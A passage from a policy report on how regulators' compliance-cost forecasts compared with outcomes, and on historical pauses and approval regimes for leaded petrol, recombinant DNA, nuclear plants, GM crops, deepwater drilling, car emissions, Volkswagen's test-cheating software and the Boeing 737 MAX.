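Some rules cost less than forecast because they removed less pollution than forecast. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tonnes of pollution at $1 million a tonne. If factories remove only 60 tonnes at that price, they spend $60 million instead of $100 million, but the air is dirtier than the public was promised. Harrington and colleagues found that many of the overestimates arose this way, because agencies had misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule or companies had not fully complied. The lead smelters are an extreme case, because they saved money largely by not doing the work.

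Where the forecast price per tonne was too high, unforeseen inventions were an important reason, especially under rules that gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution and let them choose how. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) similarly concludes from the Environmental Protection Agency's review of its mercury rule that flexible rules generally cost less and handle surprises better.

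A forecast can also look too high because the government weakened the rule after the forecast was made. Early cost estimates for the cotton dust rule were far above $280 million a year, but the early drafts were also much stricter. For grain elevators, OSHA considered requiring companies to clear dust once it was 1/64 of an inch deep, but settled on 1/8 of an inch, eight times as deep. Nobody can tell whether the stricter version would have ruined the grain companies, because they never had to comply with it.

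The Environmental Protection Agency later tested its own cost forecasts in *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (2014), which covered four cases, including limits on arsenic in drinking water and on emissions from locomotives. The results suggested that the agency tended to overestimate costs, but it had too little data on actual spending to be confident.

### When the costs were worse than expected

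The six underestimates in the larger study show that regulators can also be too optimistic. Even in the formaldehyde case, where the forecast of total costs was too high, foundries that installed ventilation paid much more for it than OSHA had expected.

Of the eight workplace rules, the lead rule came closest to bearing out the industry's warnings. Many small smelters closed in the 1980s, when the price of lead fell sharply while they were paying for both OSHA's rules and new pollution controls. It is hard to say how much OSHA contributed to the closures. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought that many more smelters would probably have closed if the industry had spent what OSHA forecast. OSHA's patchy enforcement may therefore have kept some smelters open by letting them continue to expose workers to lead.

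A rule on power presses, machines that stamp metal parts, failed in another way. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use a sensor that starts the press automatically, provided that an independent body certified the equipment. It expected this to save industry about $182 million a year. By 1994 almost nobody had adopted the sensors, because no insurer or testing organisation would certify them and risk being sued over an accident. The technology already worked in Europe, but OSHA had not checked whether anyone would certify it.

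Legal Planet notes that regulations often include an escape hatch in case compliance costs far more than expected. However, an escape hatch gives companies another reason to report high costs.

### The cost of waiting

All these figures measure what a company spends on equipment, materials and labour to keep operating under the rule. The harm from a pause comes mainly from waiting, because the company loses income while it is idle and its customers go without the product. A cheaper method can reduce compliance spending, but the harm from waiting grows every month until the pause ends.

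The best-known attempt to measure the cost of waiting concerns medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell from more than 40 before the law to about 16 afterwards. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He valued the missing drugs by what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier ones, then subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that did not work. He concluded that, on balance, patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on their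 medicines.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States and Britain in 1978 and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the fall was steeper in the United States. The law therefore probably caused only part of the decline. Peltzman's use of sales to value drugs is more doubtful. Sales show what a drug is worth only if doctors and patients can tell whether it works, and Congress passed the law because it thought they often could not. Still, even if his total is wrong, some patients went without a useful drug while its maker gathered evidence.

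The vinyl chloride figures allow a rough comparison between the cost of a pause and the cost of meeting a limit while plants keep running. American companies made about 5.2 billion pounds of the gas a year, worth about $385 million at 7.41 cents a pound. If the government had closed the plants until they could meet the 1 ppm limit, and the work had still taken 18 months, the gas makers alone would have lost about $580 million in sales. That is at least twice what they and the resin makers together spent on complying. Lost sales overstate the damage, because idle plants don't buy raw materials, and companies might have worked faster with their plants shut. But the figure also excludes losses to the resin makers and the thousands of firms that used their plastic. The estimate of 2.2 million lost jobs was irrelevant to a limit that plants could meet while running, but it would have deserved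 serious consideration under a pause.

An industry's record of overestimating compliance costs is therefore weak evidence that it is exaggerating the cost of a pause. It is better evidence of how long a conditional pause might last, because that depends on how quickly engineers can meet the condition. The time needed has varied widely. Vinyl chloride plants had seven years to comply and needed 18 months. Lead smelters had five years, but in early 1994, more than 15 years after OSHA issued the rule, most still exceeded even the older, looser limit. A pause that lasted until they met the new limit would have kept most of them closed that whole time. If the condition is a certificate, as it was for the power presses, the government also needs to find somebody willing to issue one before it orders the pause.

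## What happened when an industry was told to stop and wait?

Governments limit industries far more often than they stop them, so there are few pauses to study. The five described here affected leaded petrol, genetic engineering, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and offshore drilling. Some began without a binding order. The sellers of leaded petrol and the first genetic engineers stopped voluntarily, and European governments held up modified crops by approving none. The comparison includes these less formal pauses because they show how much an industry will restrain itself without an order, and when it starts again.

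### Leaded petrol, 1925–26

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful and efficient ones. Treating a gallon cost a penny. In 1923 the chemist Thomas Midgley calculated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it through a joint venture, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation.

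In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 men who worked with the concentrated lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the product "looney gas". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that reporters and labour activists then learned of at least six earlier deaths at plants in Dayton and Deepwater. Kovarik gives a higher total for the three sites, 19 deaths. New Jersey closed the Bayway plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded petrol.

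General Motors had already paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that eventually gave Ethyl the right to approve any paper before publication. The bureau released its reassuring findings the day after the fifth Bayway victim died. Scientists at Harvard and Yale attacked both the experiments and their funding, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925.

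Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May, two weeks before the conference met. That date comes from the official report on the affair, the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), and is supported by a delegate's remark at the conference that nobody was selling the product. Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of the conference. The halt was not complete, since drivers in southwestern Ohio were still using leaded petrol while government doctors studied its effects on them.

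Cumming could not have ordered a halt. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told the delegates that no federal law gave his service authority over the shipment of such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power, and he said he had received assurances that they would not need to use it.

Near the end of the day, New York State's health commissioner, M. Nicoll, proposed that a committee of experts study the hazard and that distribution stop until it reported. The company's representatives objected, although it had already suspended sales. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said he was inclined to agree that sales should not resume yet, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference taking a position on it. Ethyl's E. W. Webb complained of "being forced to do something which we would voluntarily do". The delegates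 gave way and unanimously passed a resolution that asked for a committee of seven to report by 1 January if possible, and praised the company's decision to stop "temporarily" as wise. Because the pause was voluntary, Ethyl could end it without permission, except where a city or state had its own ban.

At the conference, Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati who worked for the industry, made the argument that protected leaded petrol for the next four decades. He promised that Ethyl would stop selling it at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public, but said that such a useful product should not be thrown away because of opinions. This became known as Kehoe's rule, under which the product stays on sale until its critics prove harm.

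His opponents wanted the reverse. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had measured carbon monoxide in city streets. He used those measurements and the ratio of lead to carbon monoxide in exhaust to estimate that a man who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One authority held that one milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning. Henderson admitted that his figure was too high, because he had assumed that all the lead left the engine. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year, and said that someone should first prove this was not poisonous.

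Neither side had the evidence to meet the other's standard, so whichever side carried the burden of proof was going to lose. Much of the data came from the industry, and the drivers had been breathing the fumes for little more than two years. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on the work of Alan Loeb to point out that Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. If it was harmless, the company would have been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the harm for the many years it took to prove. Nobody could enforce the promise to stop, and the company had a large say in what counted as proof.

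Ethyl also argued that its additive had no substitute. In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that would do the job. Kovarik shows from the companies' own papers that this was false. Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 in a car running on a blend of petrol and alcohol, and Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington that Howard privately rated as equal or superior to Ethyl petrol. Cost is a more serious objection to the substitutes. Midgley had said that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, though Ford later reported that alcohol could be made for 10 to 20 cents. The conference never examined the question.

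The committee of seven had about seven months. It needed people who had already been exposed to leaded petrol for some time, so its investigators went to Dayton and Cincinnati and examined 252 men in five groups. They compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who handled ordinary petrol. They also examined 61 men who worked with lead dust in industry, to check that the tests could detect lead absorption. On 17 January 1926 the committee signed a report that found "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled it. A second conference adopted the report unanimously two days later.

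This was a fair reading of the evidence from healthy men with two years' exposure. The study included no women or children, and the committee warned that longer exposure to heavier traffic might still cause chronic disease. The committee also asked that Congress fund further research. But the conference had asked only for a report by a certain date, so the pause could end before the question of long-term harm was settled.

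*Ethyl Gas*, a sarcastic article by Sparks (1926) in the communist Daily Worker, noted that filling stations were advertising "Ethyl is back" by September 1926. The Public Health Service drafted regulations and left the states to adopt them. It also recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which Ethyl quickly accepted. According to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, Ethyl's acceptance relieved the government of pressure to make binding rules. Congress never funded the follow-up research. Kehoe proposed that the industry pay for it instead, and Ethyl and General Motors financed the research on tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission called Ethyl petrol entirely safe and ordered a competitor to stop disparaging it. American cars were emitting more than 200,000 tons of lead a year by the early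 1970s, when regulators began to remove it from petrol.

Ethyl most likely stopped selling because of the city and state bans and the bad publicity. Sales had continued for six months after the Bayway deaths and ended only when a national inquiry was about to begin, though Webb insisted that the board had acted "without any pressure whatsoever". The company resumed sales once the committee had reported. New York City's ban, which had the force of law, lasted more than three years.

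### Recombinant DNA, from 1974

The first genetic engineers had no product to protect when they paused some of their experiments. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some of them worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the risks or found ways to control them.

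As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the halt. Only a few could do the work, and the people asking them to stop led the field and reviewed their rivals' papers and grant applications. The halt also delayed everyone equally, so a researcher who stopped did not expect a competitor to publish first.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the halt with safety precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants.

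Two weeks later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a pause by law. Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected to scientists judging their own safety. The city council halted the riskier work for three months, then extended the halt while a board of residents, most of them laypeople, questioned experts on both sides. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council adopted these as an ordinance in February 1977. Unlike the federal guidelines, the ordinance applied to anyone working in the city. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waited out the seven-month delay. It did no obvious lasting damage, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

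The national guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Genentech, founded in 1976, was competing with university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required the highest level of containment for copying human genes, so a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert took its experiment to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, but failed to obtain the human gene. Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead, which avoided the strictest rules, and announced success in 1978. Competition also made university researchers less willing to follow the rules. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers working on the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a permitted one.

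Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored bills in 1977 to extend the rules to industry. Many biologists who had supported the original halt lobbied against the bills. They feared rigid laws and political control of research, and they had new evidence that it was very hard to make the laboratory strain of bacteria cause disease. Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn, and Congress passed none of the bills. Drug companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and from 1980 the NIH let them register their work. By then the NIH had begun to relax the rules.

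Scientists upheld the pause themselves, and the NIH's control of grants kept most of them within the rules that followed. Neither the scientists nor the NIH could put the same pressure on a private company with its own investors. The feared epidemic never came, so nobody found out whether voluntary compliance would have been enough if the danger had been real.

### Nuclear plants in California, since 1976

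California's pause on new nuclear plants has lasted about half a century. Proposition 15, on the state's June 1976 ballot, would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws, and voters rejected the initiative by about two to one. One of the new laws bars the state's energy commission from approving a new nuclear plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. In 1978 the commission concluded it could not make that finding. The law did not stop plants already running or far advanced, and the Diablo Canyon reactors opened in the 1980s.

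San Diego Gas & Electric asked the legislature to exempt its proposed Sundesert plant. The legislature refused, and the company abandoned the project in 1978. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison went to court instead, arguing that federal law preempted state law. They said Congress had given the federal government control of nuclear safety, so a state could not block plants that federal regulators were willing to license.

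The utilities won in the trial court, lost on appeal, and lost again at the Supreme Court in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Justice Byron White agreed with them that a state could not stop nuclear construction on safety grounds. But states had always decided whether they needed more electricity and what kind of plant was worth paying for. California's stated reason was that a reactor with nowhere to send its used fuel might have to shut down early or incur unpredictable costs. The court accepted this reason without investigating individual legislators' motives.

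The ruling made the legality of a pause depend on its stated purpose. If the legislature had written that reactors were dangerous, the same halt would probably have been void. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion, thought this odd and would have let states refuse reactors for safety reasons as well. A state that wants to stop an activity that federal law regulates for safety can write an economic purpose into its law, as California did, if it has a genuine economic reason.

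The condition has been very hard to meet. Utilities could not meet it by spending more or building better reactors, because only the federal government could approve a way to dispose of the waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan, and the federal government stopped funding it around 2011. California's law was still in force in 2025.

It is less clear how much construction the law prevented. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, even in states with no such restriction. Construction costs had soared, electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made financing even harder. The law may well have stopped Sundesert. For most of the years since, though, California's utilities probably would not have built a reactor anyway, and a pause is easy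 to maintain when few companies want to break it.

### Modified crops in the European Union, 1998–2004

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union (EU) did not approve any new genetically modified crops, although no European authority ever issued an order against them. A company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to one member state, and if other states objected, the decision passed to a committee of national governments and then to their ministers. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared in June 1999 that they would try to block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. The European Commission could approve a crop if the ministers failed to decide, but it did not use this power for years.

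Public distrust explains much of the delay. During the mad cow disease epidemic, British officials assured consumers that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal illness from it. When genetically modified soya arrived from America the same year, shoppers were wary of new assurances. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands, so even an approved product had few buyers.

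Some companies kept their applications open and others withdrew them. Some sold processed foods such as oils through a simpler procedure that was still available. The companies had support from governments whose farmers were losing exports. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in breach of a treaty on food and agricultural safety measures. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also found that six EU countries had no proper risk assessment to support their bans on crops the EU had already approved.

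By then the halt was over. New laws on labelling and traceability took full effect in April 2004, and the Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn the following month. The trade case may have made the EU act faster, since the Commission knew it would have to defend the delay. But the five governments had demanded those laws four years before the case began, and approvals resumed almost as soon as the laws were in place.

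The market did not recover after approval. Several countries kept their national bans, and in 2015 the EU gave its members the right to refuse cultivation on grounds other than safety. European farmers still grow very little modified maize, most of it in Spain. The companies won their legal argument and regained access to the approval system, but they could not make supermarkets stock the products.

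### Deepwater drilling, 2010

The American drilling moratorium was the clearest order to stop and the one that lost fastest in court. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. At the end of May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, halted new drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 rigs.

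Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied boats to the rigs, sued within days, and other service companies joined it. They had a strong reason to act because idle rigs did not need boats. The large oil producers did not lead the case, perhaps because they depended on the Interior Department for every future permit.

In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction on 22 June. He held that the department had not explained why one disaster justified stopping every deepwater rig, including those that had just passed inspection, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet. The department had also weakened its case with a safety report that appeared to claim outside engineers had endorsed the six-month halt. Several of them protested that the draft they had reviewed did not include it.

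Drilling did not restart, because Salazar announced at once that he would issue a new order, and no company was going to spend heavily on a well it might have to abandon within weeks. An appeals court refused the government's request to suspend the injunction, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second, with a longer explanation. The new order defined the affected rigs by their type of blowout preventer (the device meant to seal a well in an emergency) instead of by depth, but it covered nearly the same rigs. It would expire on 30 November.

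Feldman later held the department in contempt for getting around his injunction. An appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had barred the department from enforcing the first order but not from issuing another. An agency that loses in court because it justified a decision poorly can therefore often make the same decision again with better reasons.

Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October, seven weeks early, after his department had written stricter rules on well design and emergency equipment. Officials initially expected the moratorium to cause about 23,000 job losses, but a government review that September put the temporary losses at 8,000 to 12,000, partly because companies had kept many of their rig crews and used the time for maintenance.

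Companies still needed a permit for each well, and they now had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed. The department first approved a new well of the suspended type on 28 February 2011. The industry complained that the moratorium had in effect continued. The delay supported this complaint, but companies were able to meet the new condition by building shared containment equipment. The approval requirement kept the rigs idle for longer after October than the contested orders had before then.

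### Dates and conditions

| Pause | Who imposed it | What would end it | How long it lasted | What made it hold, or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Ethyl itself, under pressure from city and state bans | An expert committee's report | At least 9 months from May 1925 | The report found no grounds for a ban, and Ethyl resumed sales |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists; later the Cambridge city council | Agreed precautions; in Cambridge, a date that the council extended | About 7 months in each case | Peer pressure and grants held it; safety rules replaced it |
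| California nuclear plants | State legislature | Federal approval of a way to dispose of waste | Since 1976 | The Supreme Court upheld it, and few utilities wanted to build |
| EU modified crops | A group of member states | Laws on labelling and traceability | About 5½ years | Public distrust held it; the new laws ended it |
| US deepwater drilling | Interior secretary | A date six months away | About 4½ months, then slow permits | A second order survived the injunction; new safety rules ended it early |

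The two longest pauses were set to end when conditions were met, not on a fixed date, and the only national pause with an end date ended early. Similarly, in finance, the bank holiday of 1933 lasted about a week, while the conditional cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted seven years. But conditional pauses could also be short, as with the leaded petrol and DNA halts, which both ended within about a year.

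The difference lay in what the condition required and who could meet it. Seven experts could write a report in seven months, whether or not they had settled the question, and scientists could agree on precautions at a single meeting. Ministers needed years to negotiate the European labelling laws. Nobody in California could make the federal government open a waste repository, and the utilities could not build one themselves. A legislature that wants a pause to last until a danger is under control therefore has to describe the evidence it expects, because if it asks only for a study, the pause will end when the study is finished.

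No industry defeated any of these pauses outright in court while the pause was in force. The drilling companies came closest, but their rigs stayed idle. Lawsuits mattered less than whether companies expected to be allowed to continue, since few will invest in a well or a reactor that the government may soon stop again. The prospect of another stop deters companies less when work costs little to restart, such as selling petrol from existing pumps.

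## When have regulators been enough?

A regulator can punish a company after it breaks a rule, or it can require approval before sale. If the regulator takes two years to prove a violation and defend the penalty in court, the company can keep selling in the meantime. When approval is required first, the company loses those sales while the dispute continues.

The power to withhold approval only works if companies believe the regulator will use it, but a refusal can hurt the public as well as the company. Regulators also usually have to judge a product from the company's own tests. American officials ran into both problems when they tried to reduce pollution from cars.

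### The 90% cut in car emissions

By the late 1950s, carmakers' own researchers thought the most promising way to clean exhaust was a catalytic converter, which turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The companies were in no hurry to fit one. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), the carmakers said in March 1964, as California prepared to require exhaust controls, that they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had decided that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

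In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides would follow a year later. Companies could not sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it. Carmakers around the world said the limits were almost impossible to meet, according to Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*.

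Congress let the EPA delay the limits for one year if a company showed that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. Five companies applied in early 1972. They and others submitted data on 500 test cars. Only one car met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which the controls had to last. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, adjusted the figures for expected improvements, predicted that the companies would meet the limits, and refused the delay.

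Four of the companies sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the court ordered Ruckelshaus to reconsider because he had not shown that his predictions were reliable. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. Cars of the 1974 model year would already emit far less than uncontrolled ones, so another year at that level would add little pollution. But if Ruckelshaus was wrong about the technology, the three biggest carmakers might have no cars to sell. In theory the EPA could then have shut down the industry, but the judges assumed it never would, because about one American job in seven depended on cars.

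An EPA official had argued that the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court objected that relaxing them late would punish the company that had tried hardest to comply. Cleaner cars accelerated less well and cost more, so a company that had retooled to build them would have to compete against dirtier cars that customers preferred. The judges expected Ford to be the company harmed, because it seemed to have the best technology. But two months later, the EPA calculated that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors on 26% and Chrysler on none.

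Those figures come from Ruckelshaus's second decision, in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The decision described rapid progress. Six General Motors cars had finished the 50,000 miles, and three of them still met the limits. Ruckelshaus granted the delay anyway, because he feared factories would have to stop if the industry tried to fit ten million new devices in its first year of making them. But he set temporary limits strict enough to force converters onto new cars in California, about a tenth of the national market.

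| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limit, 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Temporary limit, 1975 models, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Temporary limit, 1975 models, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The companies had won their delay, but even outside California they now had to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by about 83% from uncontrolled levels.

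By then the industry no longer had a common position. In December 1972 the EPA found that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. The engine burned a small, rich mixture of fuel and air beside the spark plug, which ignited a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. Honda dropped its request for a postponement, as Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) describes Honda as a small carmaker that needed something its larger rivals lacked. Detroit's engineers said the engine would waste fuel, lose power and not work in big American cars, but tests by the EPA and others proved them wrong.

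Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors, which by one estimate had spent $215 million on converters, told Congress that the devices were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Engelhard, a converter maker, had also contradicted the carmakers in public. It told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier in retaliation, though Chrysler said the reason was cost. The EPA badly needed witnesses like these because the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, which left an "information vacuum", according to Vinsel in *Establishing the State of the Art*.

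Congress kept the temporary limits. General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third. But the EPA granted another one-year delay in 1975, citing a possible hazard from converters. The hazard never materialised. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit in the early 1980s. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

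The requirement for an EPA certificate did force carmakers to install catalytic converters, which they had avoided for a decade. It worked slowly because the EPA could not credibly threaten to refuse every carmaker at once. Honda and the converter suppliers strengthened the agency's position by showing that the standards could be met.

### Volkswagen's software

A certificate shows how a prototype performed in a test. The EPA had certified Chrysler's 1975 cars, for example, but later testing showed that some did not comply. The agency ordered a recall, and an appeals court upheld the order (Environmental Law Reporter, *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA*, 1980). A company can also design a product to pass the test but fail outside it.

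Volkswagen did this with diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. Software in the cars recognised the pattern of an official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Outside researchers, not the EPA, discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the back. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical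 faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found they still exceeded the limit.

The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. By 2020 it put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion.

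American law already allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that the EPA first named. The threat of that fine (Becker's *f*) didn't deter Volkswagen, probably because the people responsible didn't expect anyone to test the cars on the road and so thought the chance of being caught (*p*) was close to zero.

Outside testing was not enough by itself either. The European Commission's scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but no European authority traced the problem to Volkswagen, even though most of the affected cars were in Europe. American regulators had the same kind of evidence, but they were also willing to block sales of the company's next models.

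### Taking lead out of petrol

Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA required larger filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974, in time for the 1975 cars. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their other petrol to protect public health. The schedule that the D.C. Circuit considered in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* would have cut the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979.

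Ethyl and other manufacturers sued over the health rule. The law let the EPA restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of harm. In January 1975, two of three judges agreed. They said the EPA had to show that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). This was close to the standard of proof that had protected leaded petrol since 1925.

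The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed the decision in March 1976 by five votes to four. It held that the EPA could act before harm occurred if it judged the risk significant. Scientists still disagreed about how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol, and under the old standard that disagreement would have kept leaded petrol on sale.

The reductions supplied some of the missing evidence. Average blood lead in Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the amount of lead in petrol. When the Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules in 1982, health researchers cited these results to oppose the change, and the EPA tightened the rules instead. The old limit was an average over all petrol, so refiners could put more lead into leaded petrol as drivers switched to unleaded. The new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon applied only to leaded petrol.

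The EPA also began to let refineries that used less lead than the limit sell the difference to ones that used more. Suppose the limit is one gram per gallon, and removing half a gram from a gallon costs a modern refinery one cent and an old refinery four cents. If the modern refinery goes down to half a gram and the old one stays at one and a half, the average is still one gram, and the industry saves three cents for each pair of gallons. Refiners traded heavily, which made a quick reduction cheaper and weakened their case for a slow one.

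By the mid-1980s, more than a tenth of drivers whose cars needed unleaded petrol were illegally using leaded, often because it cost less. The EPA could monitor a few hundred refineries far more easily than millions of drivers, so it cut the limit for leaded petrol to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. Refiners that had cut lead early could save their unused allowances until the end of 1987. Congress then banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, when few stations still sold it.

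The EPA had help from the car industry, which needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, and demand for leaded petrol fell as old cars were scrapped. Unleaded sales would have grown without the health rule, but far more lead would have entered the air in the meantime. The EPA had no authority abroad, where manufacturers continued to sell the lead additive. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021.

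### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed after regulators had approved the model, killing 346 people in total. A Lion Air flight went down off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight went down near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

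The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual and not to require simulator training. If pilots had needed simulator time, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

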